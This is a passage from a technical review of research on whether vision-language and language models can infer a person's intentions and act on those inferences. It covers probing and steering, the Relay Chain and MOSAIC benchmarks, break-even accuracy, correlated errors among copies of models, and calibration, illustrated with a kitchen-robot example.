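I = E[maxₐ′ U(a′, s)] − maxₐ′ E[U(a′, s)]

R is the loss from not choosing the best action given the model's own beliefs, and I is the loss from not knowing the situation for certain. Suppose the robot's model gives an 80% chance that the woman wants her mug and a 20% chance that she wants to water the plants, and that the right help is worth 10 and the wrong help 0. Fetching the mug is then worth 8 on average, and filling the watering can is worth 2. If the robot fills the can, R is 6 and I is 2, so most of the expected loss comes from not acting on the model's beliefs. The beliefs also need checking, because if she wanted her mug but the model were certain that she wanted to water the plants, the robot would fill the can and both R and I would be zero.

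Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, in a text-based maze where it had to keep track of its own position, a key and a door. Reasoning before acting lowered R from 0.467 to 0.268 but raised I from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs, but those beliefs became harder to read from its internal activity. The researchers had to estimate U from the model's own choices, and before reasoning their estimate predicted only 29.2% of new choices among four directions. Some of the R measured before reasoning may therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the model was aiming for.

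### Probes and steering

To measure what a model believes without asking it, researchers look at the numbers that each of its layers produces while it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. If h is a list of them and w is a list of weights, the probe estimates the probability that something is true as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Researchers fit w on examples with known answers and test it on new ones. Such probes include the classifiers that predicted which landmark a simulated agent would cover and those that recovered a car's speed from the activity inside VLMs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes to read characters' beliefs from text models, though the models represented the belief of an all-seeing observer more clearly. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in VLMs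 also carried information about an agent's belief.

A successful probe shows only that the model's internal activity contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can shift that activity along the direction v that the probe found and see whether the answer changes. This is called activation steering, and VisionToM's corrections were a form of it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains the logic for true and false statements. If a model represents truth along v, adding v while it processes a false statement should make it respond as if the statement were true.

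Most researchers who steer beliefs check whether the model's answers about beliefs change. *CARD* (Cross-Axis Routing Diagnostic; Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) also checks whether the model's answers about what to do change.

### Two levers and a traveller

The Relay Chain test uses an 11-by-11 grid. Two agents each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, and a third, the traveller, has to pass through both gates. Each agent sees only what is within five cells of it. A lever-holder should let go once it has seen the traveller cross, but if it lets go too early, the gate closes on the traveller.

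Each of the 444 scenarios has two versions, one with the lever close enough to the gate for its holder to see the crossing and one with the lever too far away. There are also counter-scenarios, in which the traveller stops three cells short of the gate. The VLM sees four to eight frames and answers three questions about one agent. The right answers for a lever-holder are as follows.

| | Crosses in view | Crosses out of view | Stops short, gate in view | Stops short, gate out of view |
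|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: did it see the crossing? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knowledge: could it tell whether the traveller had crossed? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Action: should it let go now? | Yes | No | No | No |

Majumdar and colleagues added the counter-scenarios to expose models that always give the safe answer. The counter-scenarios can't do this for lever-holders, because the safe answer, "keep holding", is right in both. Only the case in which the traveller crosses in view exposes a model that always keeps holding. The counter-scenarios do expose models that let go whenever the lever is near the gate.

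### Steering moved the belief answers but hardly the actions

The researchers tested four open VLMs with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They pushed 56 attention heads at once along the belief direction, by ten standard deviations one way and then the other. The last two columns of the table show how often the answer for the first lever-holder differed between the two pushes. All figures are percentages.

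| Model | Probe accuracy | Belief question right, event in view | Belief question right, event out of view | Belief answers changed | Action answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81.5 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.5 | 79.3 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 78.1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.3 | 89.3 | 2.0 | 31.9 | 5.6 |

Without steering, all four models told both lever-holders to keep holding in every case. Steering rarely changed this, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent the partner's belief but don't use it to choose an action. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also always told the first lever-holder to keep holding, however the researchers steered it.

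They then tried to remove the belief direction instead of strengthening it. If z is the activity of one attention head, u the probe's direction and σ the usual spread of activity along it, they computed

z′ = z − cσ(u·z)u

with c between 0.5 and 5. This changed the belief answers, but the difference in action accuracy between the two views stayed the same. The removal is complete only when cσ = 1, so it may have been partial in some heads and excessive in others.

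Changing the prompt didn't reliably help either. The researchers tried 12 versions, including some that stated the consequences of each mistake, gave worked examples or spelled out the rule for letting go. They report that none made the action depend on the belief. However, five of the 192 combinations of prompt, model and agent passed the researchers' own test, which required more than 50% accuracy both when the agent could see the event and when it couldn't. With the consequences stated, Gemma-4 was right about the second lever-holder 70% of the time when that agent could see the event and 86% when it couldn't. A model that always gave the same answer couldn't do that. So one of these models can act differently depending on what the lever-holder can see, or at least on how far the lever is from the gate, but only with the right prompt.

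### Could the steering have missed an effect?

When a model always answers "keep holding", a push could raise the probability of letting go from 1% to 30% without changing the answer. Measuring that probability would be a more sensitive test than counting changed answers.

Pushing InternVL2.5 along the direction for knowledge, instead of belief, did change 15.3% of its answers about the first lever-holder's action. Majumdar and colleagues describe such changes as cancelling out, but accuracy differed by 13.9 points between the two pushes. Their statistical bound is also loose enough that steering could improve action accuracy by up to 18.7 points, compared with 22.9 for the belief question.

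The effect of an edit also depends on where in the model researchers make it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) edited a text model's beliefs about which flights a user preferred. Editing one layer at one text position did nothing, but editing eight layers across 33 positions changed the recommendation. Majumdar and colleagues steered many heads, but in the main experiment only at the last position. They also tried steering at the end of the images in Qwen2-VL, where action accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

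Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble with gpt-oss-20b. Their steering direction produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction, whereas adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice usually changed the action. They say the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information. Intervening worked better in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where strengthening a text model's unchosen belief moved its decision in the expected direction more often than chance.

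Changes in a model's answers about belief don't prove that those answers depend on a representation of belief, either. To check that their method worked, Majumdar and colleagues applied it to questions about pictures of simple objects. Pushing Gemma-4 along the direction for shape raised its counting accuracy from 20% to 80%, while pushing it along the direction for counting raised it to only 46%. Such a large push evidently changes more than the concept it targets.

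### Does the probe read the partner's belief?

To train the belief probe, the researchers showed the model a clip with either a statement, such as that the lever-holder saw the traveller cross, or its negation. The probe learned to distinguish the true version from the false one. It could do so using the model's representation of what the lever-holder believes, but it could also use whether the model represents the statement as true, or just the wording.

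Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show this happening in text models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was almost perfect on new statements of this kind, but it labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. It had learned something about the form of the sentence. The same method found something closer to truth only in later layers.

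The checks in the CARD study don't exclude these explanations. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the original probes had found a real pattern, but it could be in the statements' truth or in their wording. When the researchers gave the model the all-seeing view for both statements, so that only the text differed, the best probes were about as accurate as before. In Qwen2-VL, the probe for belief was also as accurate after the first quarter of an episode as at the end, although the traveller usually would not have crossed by then.

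In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe's accuracy with a floor, the accuracy that simple features of the input already allow. When Garg applied this to four well-known studies of language models, the text alone explained much of some results. For Relay Chain, a fair test would keep the statement the same and change only what the lever-holder can see. In the kitchen example, the test would pair the statement "she knows the mug is on the table" with two clips, one in which she watches her flatmate move the mug and one in which she is at the door. A probe for her belief should give different results for the two clips.

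The models' answers are further evidence against the conclusion. When the crossing happened out of view, they were right only 2–31% of the time about whether the lever-holder had seen it. They mostly answered according to whether the traveller had crossed, so a lever-holder that acted on their answers would let go after a crossing it couldn't have seen. For the belief question, at least, much of the inference seems to be missing.

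The knowledge question gives better evidence of an unused inference. For the first lever-holder, InternVL2.5 answered "yes" 99% of the time when the traveller crossed in view. It answered "no" 89% of the time when the traveller crossed out of view, and at least 93% of the time when the traveller stopped short. Some of these answers are wrong, because a lever-holder with a clear view can tell that nobody has crossed. But nearly all of them would be right if the question were whether the lever-holder should let go. The model could therefore make the distinction it needed, yet it always had the lever-holder keep holding the lever. It may have worked out the distinction only because the question prompted it to, which is the case in between.

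### Two boxes and a partner who knows

In Relay Chain, the model answers a question about what someone else should do. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark in which the model has to act itself. Two agents stand in a simulated room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. The first agent, Marie, knows which one, and the second has to work it out from her movements, gaze, facial expression and speech. They take turns for ten rounds and talk in three of them, and then the box nearest to the second agent opens.

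Marie either helps or competes. In half the trials, she is also told to consider what the other agent will think, so when competing she should lead it to the wrong box. Yan and colleagues scored her movement +1 if she was nearer to the reward in most rounds and −1 if nearer to the other box, then averaged the scores over the trials. A similar score, also from −1 to +1, measures how often the other agent chose the box that her movement and gaze indicated.

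The researchers ran 200 trials with each of 11 open VLMs, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Three of the models mostly failed to reach either box, and several others favoured the same box wherever the reward was. Qwen3-VL-4B produced clear movements when Marie was competing, with scores of 0.82 and 0.72, and the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 signalled clearly when she was helping. But with both models, the second agent scored close to zero for following those signals. Telling Marie to consider the other agent's thoughts did not reliably change the outcomes.

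In one trial with Qwen3-VL-8B, Marie correctly said which box held the treasure, and the second agent acknowledged it. But the second agent's recorded preferences stayed at zero, and it took a single step towards the wrong box. It seems not to have used what it had inferred, though one trial can't show how common that is. It also had a reason to be cautious, since its prompt didn't mention whether Marie wanted to help. Most of the results don't show whether an agent failed to infer something or failed to act on it, because the study doesn't independently test what each agent had understood.

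Replacing the image with a blank one sometimes improved the signals. With the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, it raised Marie's movement score in one of the helping conditions from 0.04 to 0.56 and her gaze score from 0.12 to 0.54. Yan and colleagues suggest that the original picture distracted the model. The text already listed the positions of both agents and both boxes, along with Marie's preferred box, so removing the picture took away little information she needed. In MiniCPM-V 4.5, the only other model tested this way, the signals hardly changed.

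One system, PCM-LLM, did well in every condition. It has an explicit module for tracking beliefs and produced the expected outcome in 70–92% of trials. When Marie was competing and was meant to deceive, the second agent tended to choose the box her signals pointed away from, as the designers intended.

This doesn't show that adding such a module would fix the VLMs. The same three researchers had built PCM-LLM earlier, with hand-specified rules for how an agent's beliefs and feelings affect its movements. A planning program chooses the actions, while the language model handles the conversation and updates the agents' preferences. When PCM-LLM plays both roles, Marie's signals come from the same rules that the other agent uses to interpret them. Yan and colleagues present PCM-LLM as proof that the task is possible, not as a like-for-like comparison. A fairer test would run one VLM with and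 without the module. Pairing a VLM with PCM-LLM, in each role, would show whether the VLM has trouble sending signals or reading them.

### Training a model to act on its beliefs

Yan and colleagues also trained two of the InternVL3.5 models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions. Both did worse when Marie was helping, and the second agent still didn't follow her signals, which suggests that learning to copy actions doesn't necessarily teach a model the beliefs that made them sensible.

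Tsvilodub and colleagues studied training that did more to connect inference with action. In their task, a text model sees which flights a user chooses and then recommends one of three new ones. They compared a version of Gemma-2 9B trained on the user's true choices with one trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, which reflect what the evidence so far supports. The first agreed with the Bayesian program 69% of the time and the second 84%.

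The researchers then used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user and gave them to an ordinary program that calculated the best recommendation. Agreement rose to 78% for the model trained on true choices and 86% for the second model. The first model had been losing 9 points by not fully using its beliefs, and the second only 2. The remaining disagreement came from inaccurate beliefs or poor probe readings. When the researchers edited the beliefs directly, the second model's recommendations changed as they should much more often than the first model's did.

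Nobody has shown that this works for a VLM watching a person. Training a VLM to control a robot may make the problem worse. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tested VLMs trained this way on tasks that require general knowledge and found that the middle layers often still contained information about the right answer. This information faded towards the final layers, which determine the robot's movements.

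## How accurate an inference must be, and what happens when errors are shared

A robot that acts on its inferences will sometimes act on wrong ones. The woman can make her own coffee, so a wrong guess may leave her worse off than no help at all. The accuracy the robot needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do. When several robots watch her, or one robot infers several things, it also depends on whether the mistakes happen together.

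*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) works out both effects mathematically and tests them in three simulated tasks. The language models in those tests read text transcripts and game states, not images. The arithmetic applies to any observer, but VLMs watching through cameras might share more or fewer errors than these models did.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose we score the robot's help on a scale where 0 is the result of doing nothing and 1 is the result of acting on a correct inference. Let a be the robot's accuracy and ℓ the value of acting on a wrong inference. The average benefit of acting is then

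B = a + (1 − a)ℓ

If ℓ is negative, this is above zero only when a is greater than (1 − a)|ℓ|, which rearranges to

a > |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, below which the robot would do better to ignore its inferences. Suppose correct help saves the woman one minute. The mistakes in the table are invented examples.

| What the robot does when she wanted tea | Her loss | ℓ | Break-even accuracy |
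|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the coffee machine, which she has to switch off and empty | 1 minute | −1 | 50% |
| Fills her only clean mug with coffee | 2 minutes | −2 | 67% |
| Uses up the milk, so she has to go out for more | 9 minutes | −9 | 90% |

If the probabilities in the inverse planning example are reliable, the robot can start the machine as soon as she takes the mug (54%). It should wait until she walks to the left cupboard (89%) before filling the mug, and until she opens the cupboard (94%) before using the milk. An observer that was right only 46.6% of the time, o3's average accuracy at predicting next actions on VS-Bench, shouldn't take any of these three actions.

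If a wrong guess does no harm, there is no break-even accuracy. For example, a robot that merely moves closer to the counter can act on any guess, however uncertain. The break-even accuracy also depends on how well people manage alone. When Beaumaster and Schrater simulated workers who did nothing until a coordinator directed them, it disappeared, because a wrong direction had no work to disrupt.

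### How the threshold moves with the cost of a mistake

In each of the three tasks, the researchers gave a program correct beliefs about its teammates, introduced errors to bring them to a known accuracy, and found the accuracy at which acting on the beliefs did no better than ignoring them.

In task assignment, 12 workers follow hidden rules and choose suitable tasks if left alone, while a coordinator reassigns one worker each round. In Level-Based Foraging, a coordinator sends groups of agents to collect food, and a group fails if its combined skill is too low. In a four-player version of Hanabi, each player reads hints by one of two conventions. Under the first, a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep these cards", and the second reverses these meanings. Anyone giving a hint has to infer which convention the receiver uses.

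| Task | How the cost of a mistake rises | Threshold at lowest cost | Threshold at highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | From a wasted round to losing the worker for several rounds | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Foraging | Penalty for a failed attempt rises from 0 to 1 | 32% | 64% |
| Hanabi | From five lives to one | 62.1% | 84.5% |

The formula's thresholds for task assignment were within one percentage point of the measured ones. These thresholds imply that, at the lowest cost, a wrong belief did about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one did good. At the highest cost, the ratio was about 3.5.

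However, some errors never lead to the penalized outcome. A coordinator that underestimates a forager's skill sends too many agents, which wastes effort but never causes a failed attempt, so the threshold for these errors stayed at 69.7% whatever the penalty. In task assignment, the threshold for confusing two rules that suit the same type of task was only 26.1% at every penalty, while the threshold for confusing rules that suit different types rose from 69.3% to 81.9% as the penalty increased. Similarly, if a robot only opens a cupboard for the woman, mistaking cocoa for coffee does no harm because both are on the left, but mistaking tea for coffee sends it to the wrong side. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

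### When two beliefs are wrong together

Suppose two robots carry a hot tray behind the woman, and each has to judge whether she is about to step back. Each is right 80% of the time, and either can stop the tray, so they collide with her only if both misread her. Both misread her 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

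Now suppose one robot fetches ground coffee and the other fetches a filter paper, and she can brew only if both have worked out what she wants. The probability that at least one robot is wrong is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, if their errors are independent, and 20% if their errors are fully shared. So for the same accuracy, sharing errors makes the robots five times as likely to hit her with the tray but nearly halves their failures with the coffee.

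The two effects are linked. If each robot errs with probability q,

P(at least one wrong) = 2q − P(both wrong)

so anything that makes them fail together more often also makes it less likely that at least one fails. Beaumaster and Schrater describe damage as compounding when a second error does more harm than it would alone, as with the tray, and as overlapping when it does less, as with the coffee. They proved that errors which tend to occur together lower the expected benefit in the first case and raise it in the second.

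In Hanabi, if one player misreads a teammate's convention, another can still give the hint that saves an important card, so the team has some protection when players make different errors. But when the team has only one life, a single misread hint can end the game. With two or more lives, giving all observers the same wrong beliefs lowered the team's performance by 0.17–0.35 on a scale where perfect information is worth 1, and the team lost 28–36% more of the important cards. With one life, the researchers had predicted that sharing errors would help overall, but the benefit and harm cancelled out.

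These results also show why no single accuracy threshold can be right for every observer. With five lives and 70% accuracy, acting on beliefs gained the team 0.26 when errors were independent but lost it 0.09 when they were shared.

### Copies of a model make the same mistakes

To see how much real models share errors, Beaumaster and Schrater gave five language models the transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games. Each model had to name every player's convention four times per game. Three answers from the same model stood in for three observers of a teammate. The table covers only teammates who had received a hint, because the models had no evidence about the others.

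| Observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number of observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Mix of four Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
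| Mix of three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 20.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the error of a single observer fell by almost two thirds, but the chance that all three were wrong fell by less than half. The last column shows how many independent observers of the same accuracy would fail together equally often. Since n independent observers with error rate q are all wrong with probability qⁿ, setting this equal to the measured rate P gives

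n_eff = ln P / ln q

This number ranges from 3, if three observers' errors are independent, to 1, if they always err together. For three copies of Opus 5.5 it is 1.11, so the second and third copies add very little. One copy misreads 11.5% of these teammates, and all three misread the same 9.0%. Opus 5.5's team still fails less often than GPT-5.4-mini's, so the low number doesn't make Opus 5.5 a worse choice.

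Accuracy can rise without making a team much safer. Suppose a model always misreads one teammate in ten and has a 20% chance of misreading each of the others. Its error rate is 28%, and three copies are all wrong 10.7% of the time. If a better version never misreads the others, the error rate falls to 10%, but three copies are still all wrong 10% of the time because they all misread the same teammates. The real models behaved much like this. When one answer about a hinted teammate was wrong, the other three were also wrong 41% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 78% of the time for Opus 5.5.

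Much of the overlap arises because some teammates' intentions are hard for any model to infer. A statistical model based only on each teammate's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted most of the joint failures. But Opus 5.5's actual joint failure rate over all teammates was 1.66 times the predicted rate, so its copies also shared mistakes that those two factors don't explain. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess.

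### More reasoning and mixed teams

Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer didn't help. At maximum effort it used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but in the 125 games tested, its accuracy on hinted teammates stayed at 86.9% and its effective number of observers was 1.10. Longer reasoning can resolve hesitation, but the copies already mostly agreed on their wrong answers, and reasoning can't add evidence to a two-round transcript. Longer reasoning did weaken the copies' shared habit of answering "A", the first convention listed, for teammates who had received no hint. They gave that answer 69% of the time, down from 89%.

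Mixing models made shared errors less common. The four Claude models were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, but three different ones all misread a hinted teammate only 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5. Replacing one Claude model with GPT-5.4-mini gave the same joint failure rate, although it lowered average accuracy further. Mixing removes mistakes specific to one model, but not those caused by a teammate who is hard to read.

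It would suit the robots with the tray better than the robots fetching coffee supplies. Fetching the supplies requires both robots to be right, so less accurate members and less overlap between their errors would each make failure more likely.

### Two ways an accuracy threshold can fail

The researchers compared each team's accuracy with the threshold for independent errors and checked whether acting on its inferences had helped. In Hanabi, the threshold was too lenient. Five of the teams or team settings that met it clearly did worse than if they had ignored their inferences. One was a team of Sonnet 5.5 copies with two lives. Three others used a single answer for every observer, which removes all redundancy. The two cases with GPT-5.4-mini were marginal because its accuracy was close to the threshold.

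In task assignment, the accuracy threshold was too strict. Sonnet 5.5 identified the workers' rules correctly only 49.6% of the time, far below any of the thresholds, but acting on its answers still gained 0.22–0.32. Only 1% of its errors were the heavily penalized kind, confusing one type of task with another. Haiku 4.5, with 33.0% accuracy, gained 0.18 when the penalty for mistakes was low but appeared to lose 0.13 when it was highest. Small classifiers trained for the task were right 42–53% of the time and helped in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty.

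The rejections in task assignment were mostly due to how harmful particular errors were, not to errors being correlated. Separate thresholds for minor and serious errors would have prevented many of these rejections, but would not have solved the problem in Hanabi, where the harm came from several observers making the same error.

### The Blind-Spot Gate

Beaumaster and Schrater propose to estimate the benefit of acting before putting a model to work. Their formula, the Blind-Spot Gate, is

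B̂ = b₀ + Σᵤ qᵤcᵤ + Σᵤ<ᵥ (qᵤqᵥ + λΔᵤᵥ)Iᵤᵥ

and the team should act only if B̂ is above zero. Here b₀ is the benefit when every belief is correct, qᵤ is how often the model gets belief u wrong, and cᵤ is the change in benefit when only that belief is wrong. The interaction Iᵤᵥ is the further change when beliefs u and v are both wrong. The dependence Δᵤᵥ is how much more often that happens than it would if the errors were independent:

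Δᵤᵥ = P(both wrong) − qᵤqᵥ

Setting λ to 1 counts this dependence in full.

For the robots with the tray, doing nothing means waiting until the woman has moved. Let b₀ be 1, let one wrong robot change the benefit by −0.1, and let two wrong robots change it by a further −6, because they burn her. Each is wrong 20% of the time. With independent errors, the estimate is

1 − 0.04 − 6 × 0.04 = 0.72

so they should go ahead. With fully shared errors, Δ is 0.16, and the estimate becomes

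1 − 0.04 − 6 × 0.20 = −0.24

so they should wait.

To measure how much harm wrong beliefs do and how they interact, the researchers replayed games in a simulator with one or two wrong beliefs inserted. They need the model's error rates, but the model never has to play. They tested the gate on 57 combinations of language-model team and task setting. They used half of the episodes to make each decision and the other half to score it, and repeated this with 20 random splits. In the table, a clear mistake is a statistically significant one, and the loss is the average benefit forgone compared with always deciding correctly.

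| Basis for the decision | Clear harmful approvals per split | Clear harmful rejections per split | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.056 |
| Cost of single errors | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.085 |
| Single errors and pairs, assuming independence | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.023 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.021 |
| Trying the model out | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Trying it out, approving only if confident of a benefit | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.021 |

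Testing a model directly gave the smallest loss when many games were available. In Hanabi, the gate did better with up to about 20 games of the model, the two methods were level at 40, and direct testing did better from 80. The gate could therefore be useful where tests are expensive or dangerous, as with a hot tray.

Beaumaster and Schrater also tested the gate on models they had not used to develop it. For the task-assignment classifiers, judging by accuracy rejected all 21 combinations and lost 0.479 on average, while the gate approved about 19 and lost 0.004. For a Bayesian program that inferred Hanabi conventions, judging by accuracy led to at least one clear harmful approval in 17 of 20 splits. The gate did so in one split, though the researchers had predicted none.

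The gate needs a simulator that accepts inserted beliefs and responds realistically to them. In the kitchen, the simulator must reproduce how the woman reacts when a robot misunderstands her, which is much harder than simulating a card game. The formula also ignores effects that appear only when three or more beliefs are wrong, and it assumes that errors are no more common in situations where they do more harm. The omitted effects mattered in task assignment, where Haiku 4.5 made about eight errors per episode. Its errors came in consistent groups that did little damage, so acting on its answers helped when mistakes had minor consequences, although the gate's recommendation was not to act on them.

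A less demanding precaution in Hanabi was to withhold any hint that depended on a teammate's convention until there was some evidence about it. After watching for one round, a team that used the Bayesian program with this precaution gained at least 0.30, while one that acted on every belief lost 0.18–0.74.

### People share errors too

Beaumaster and Schrater looked for the same pattern in three existing datasets, in which 2,571 people labelled photographs, 2,442 people judged which emotion an actor was portraying in a short clip, and 6,608 people forecast world events. For the photographs, three people judging the same item were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For both the clips and the forecasts, they were all wrong 2.7 times as often.

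As with the models, joint failure fell much more slowly than it would have if errors were independent. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% that independence would predict. Shared errors were an advantage for tasks that need every forecast to be right. Three forecasters from the top third were all correct on 64.5% of questions, compared with a predicted 55.5%.

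Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to err together than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than members of different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so this doesn't prove that sharing forecasts caused the overlap in errors. The result does resemble that of the Hanabi teams that used one answer for every observer.

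People's judgments can also fall below break-even accuracy. In the negotiation game Diplomacy, players correctly judged whether a message was a lie 91.4% of the time, but trusting every message would have been right 94.9% of the time. Acting on their suspicions would be better than trusting every message only if believing a lie did more than six times as much harm as a false accusation.

### Shared errors in other language models

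Models' errors also overlap on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 text models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was correct on 98.4% of them.

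Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used a different formula for the effective number of votes, based on the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which implies about 2.6 independent judges by Beaumaster and Schrater's formula, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the method. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The equivalent number of independent judges fell to 1.93 when only one model from each family was used, and to 1.94 with step-by-step reasoning. Panels of people judging the same sentences were equivalent to an estimated 4.0–5.8 independent judges, based on ten people per question.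 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting errors, with an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, against a typical 0.1–0.3 between people.

Agents that reason alike can get stuck when they predict one another, as in Mu and colleagues' game of choosing A or B. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B choose among eight targets at the same time, without communicating. In some games they had to pick the same target, and in others they had to pick different ones. In a tabletop version, the agents predicted each other's choice with over 90% accuracy when they had to pick the same target, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to pick different ones. They needed predictions least when they had to pick the same target, since agents that made no predictions completed 96.7% of those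 games across all versions.

When two copies of the same model each predicted what the other would do, they succeeded 71.1% of the time. Replacing one copy with Gemma-4-26B raised this to 83.8%, but replacing it with Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, lowered it to 66.2%, so a different partner helped only if it was also capable. Two copies of the original model succeeded 99.6% of the time when they instead divided the work based on the scene and their assigned roles of leader and follower.

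### Shared errors in vision-language models

VLMs share errors about images as well. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 open VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images. Their errors correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and by another measure, all 17 were worth only 2.5–3.6 independent voters. On 1.5–6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Combining each family's answers into one before the final vote corrected some of these errors, but on one question set it also led to wrong answers on some easy questions, because it gave weak families more influence.

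Asking one VLM repeatedly helps even less. In *Diversity Matters*, Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) took a majority vote over 16 answers from each of seven open VLMs. When the models answered directly, the vote improved accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases, because the 16 answers were nearly identical. When they reasoned step by step, the vote improved accuracy by 2–4 points. The largest models gained least because their answers varied least. Reasoning helped here by making each model's answers more varied, although in Kohli's panel it made different models more alike.

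Commercial models also tend to fail in similar ways. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 17,056 questions about photographs. For any two models, both were wrong on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If two models each failed on a fifth of the questions independently, that share would be only 11%. When both were wrong, GPT-5 put their errors in the same category, such as counting or spatial relations, 71–76% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because a few categories can account for most errors.

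Even models from 2026 can fail in similar ways. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, to follow one wire in a picture of several. For each model, 40–54% of the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire. Robots that used these models to track the woman as she passed other people might similarly switch to tracking someone else.

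*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence, reporting that six frontier VLMs mostly solved different questions in a hard visual test. But the best of them, GPT-5.5, solved only 10.6%, so any three must all have failed on at least 68% of the questions. Combining different models can help on such a test, but a team of three would still usually fail.

None of these visual tests measures how well models infer what a person intends, and the models in each test saw the same pictures. Two robots in a kitchen would have different views, so even two copies of one model could make different mistakes. For example, the mug might hide a tea bag from one camera but not the other. The copies would still share errors that come from expectation, such as assuming that anyone with a mug at eight in the morning wants coffee.

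## Deciding when to trust an inferred intention

Error rates and break-even accuracy describe how a robot does on average, but in the kitchen the robot has to decide whether to act on one particular guess. That guess can be wrong for two reasons. The robot may have misread what the woman did or said, for example by mistaking which cupboard she opened. Or it may have read this correctly, but her actions or words were a poor guide to what she wanted, because her plan changed or because she meant to mislead. A robot that judges its own accuracy well can allow for misreading, but this doesn't protect it from a misleading partner.

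### What a stated confidence is worth

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that if a robot model is well calibrated, an outcome it predicts with 95% confidence should occur about 95% of the time.

Suppose the robot has guessed the woman's drink on 100 mornings and stated its confidence each time. The numbers are invented.

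| Stated confidence | Guesses | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The robot is overconfident by 20 points on half the mornings and by 10 on the other half. The average gap, 15 points, is its expected calibration error (ECE). Using up the last of the milk has a break-even accuracy of 90%, so the robot would go ahead whenever it was 90% confident. But at that confidence it is right only 70% of the time, so the woman would lose two minutes on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2).

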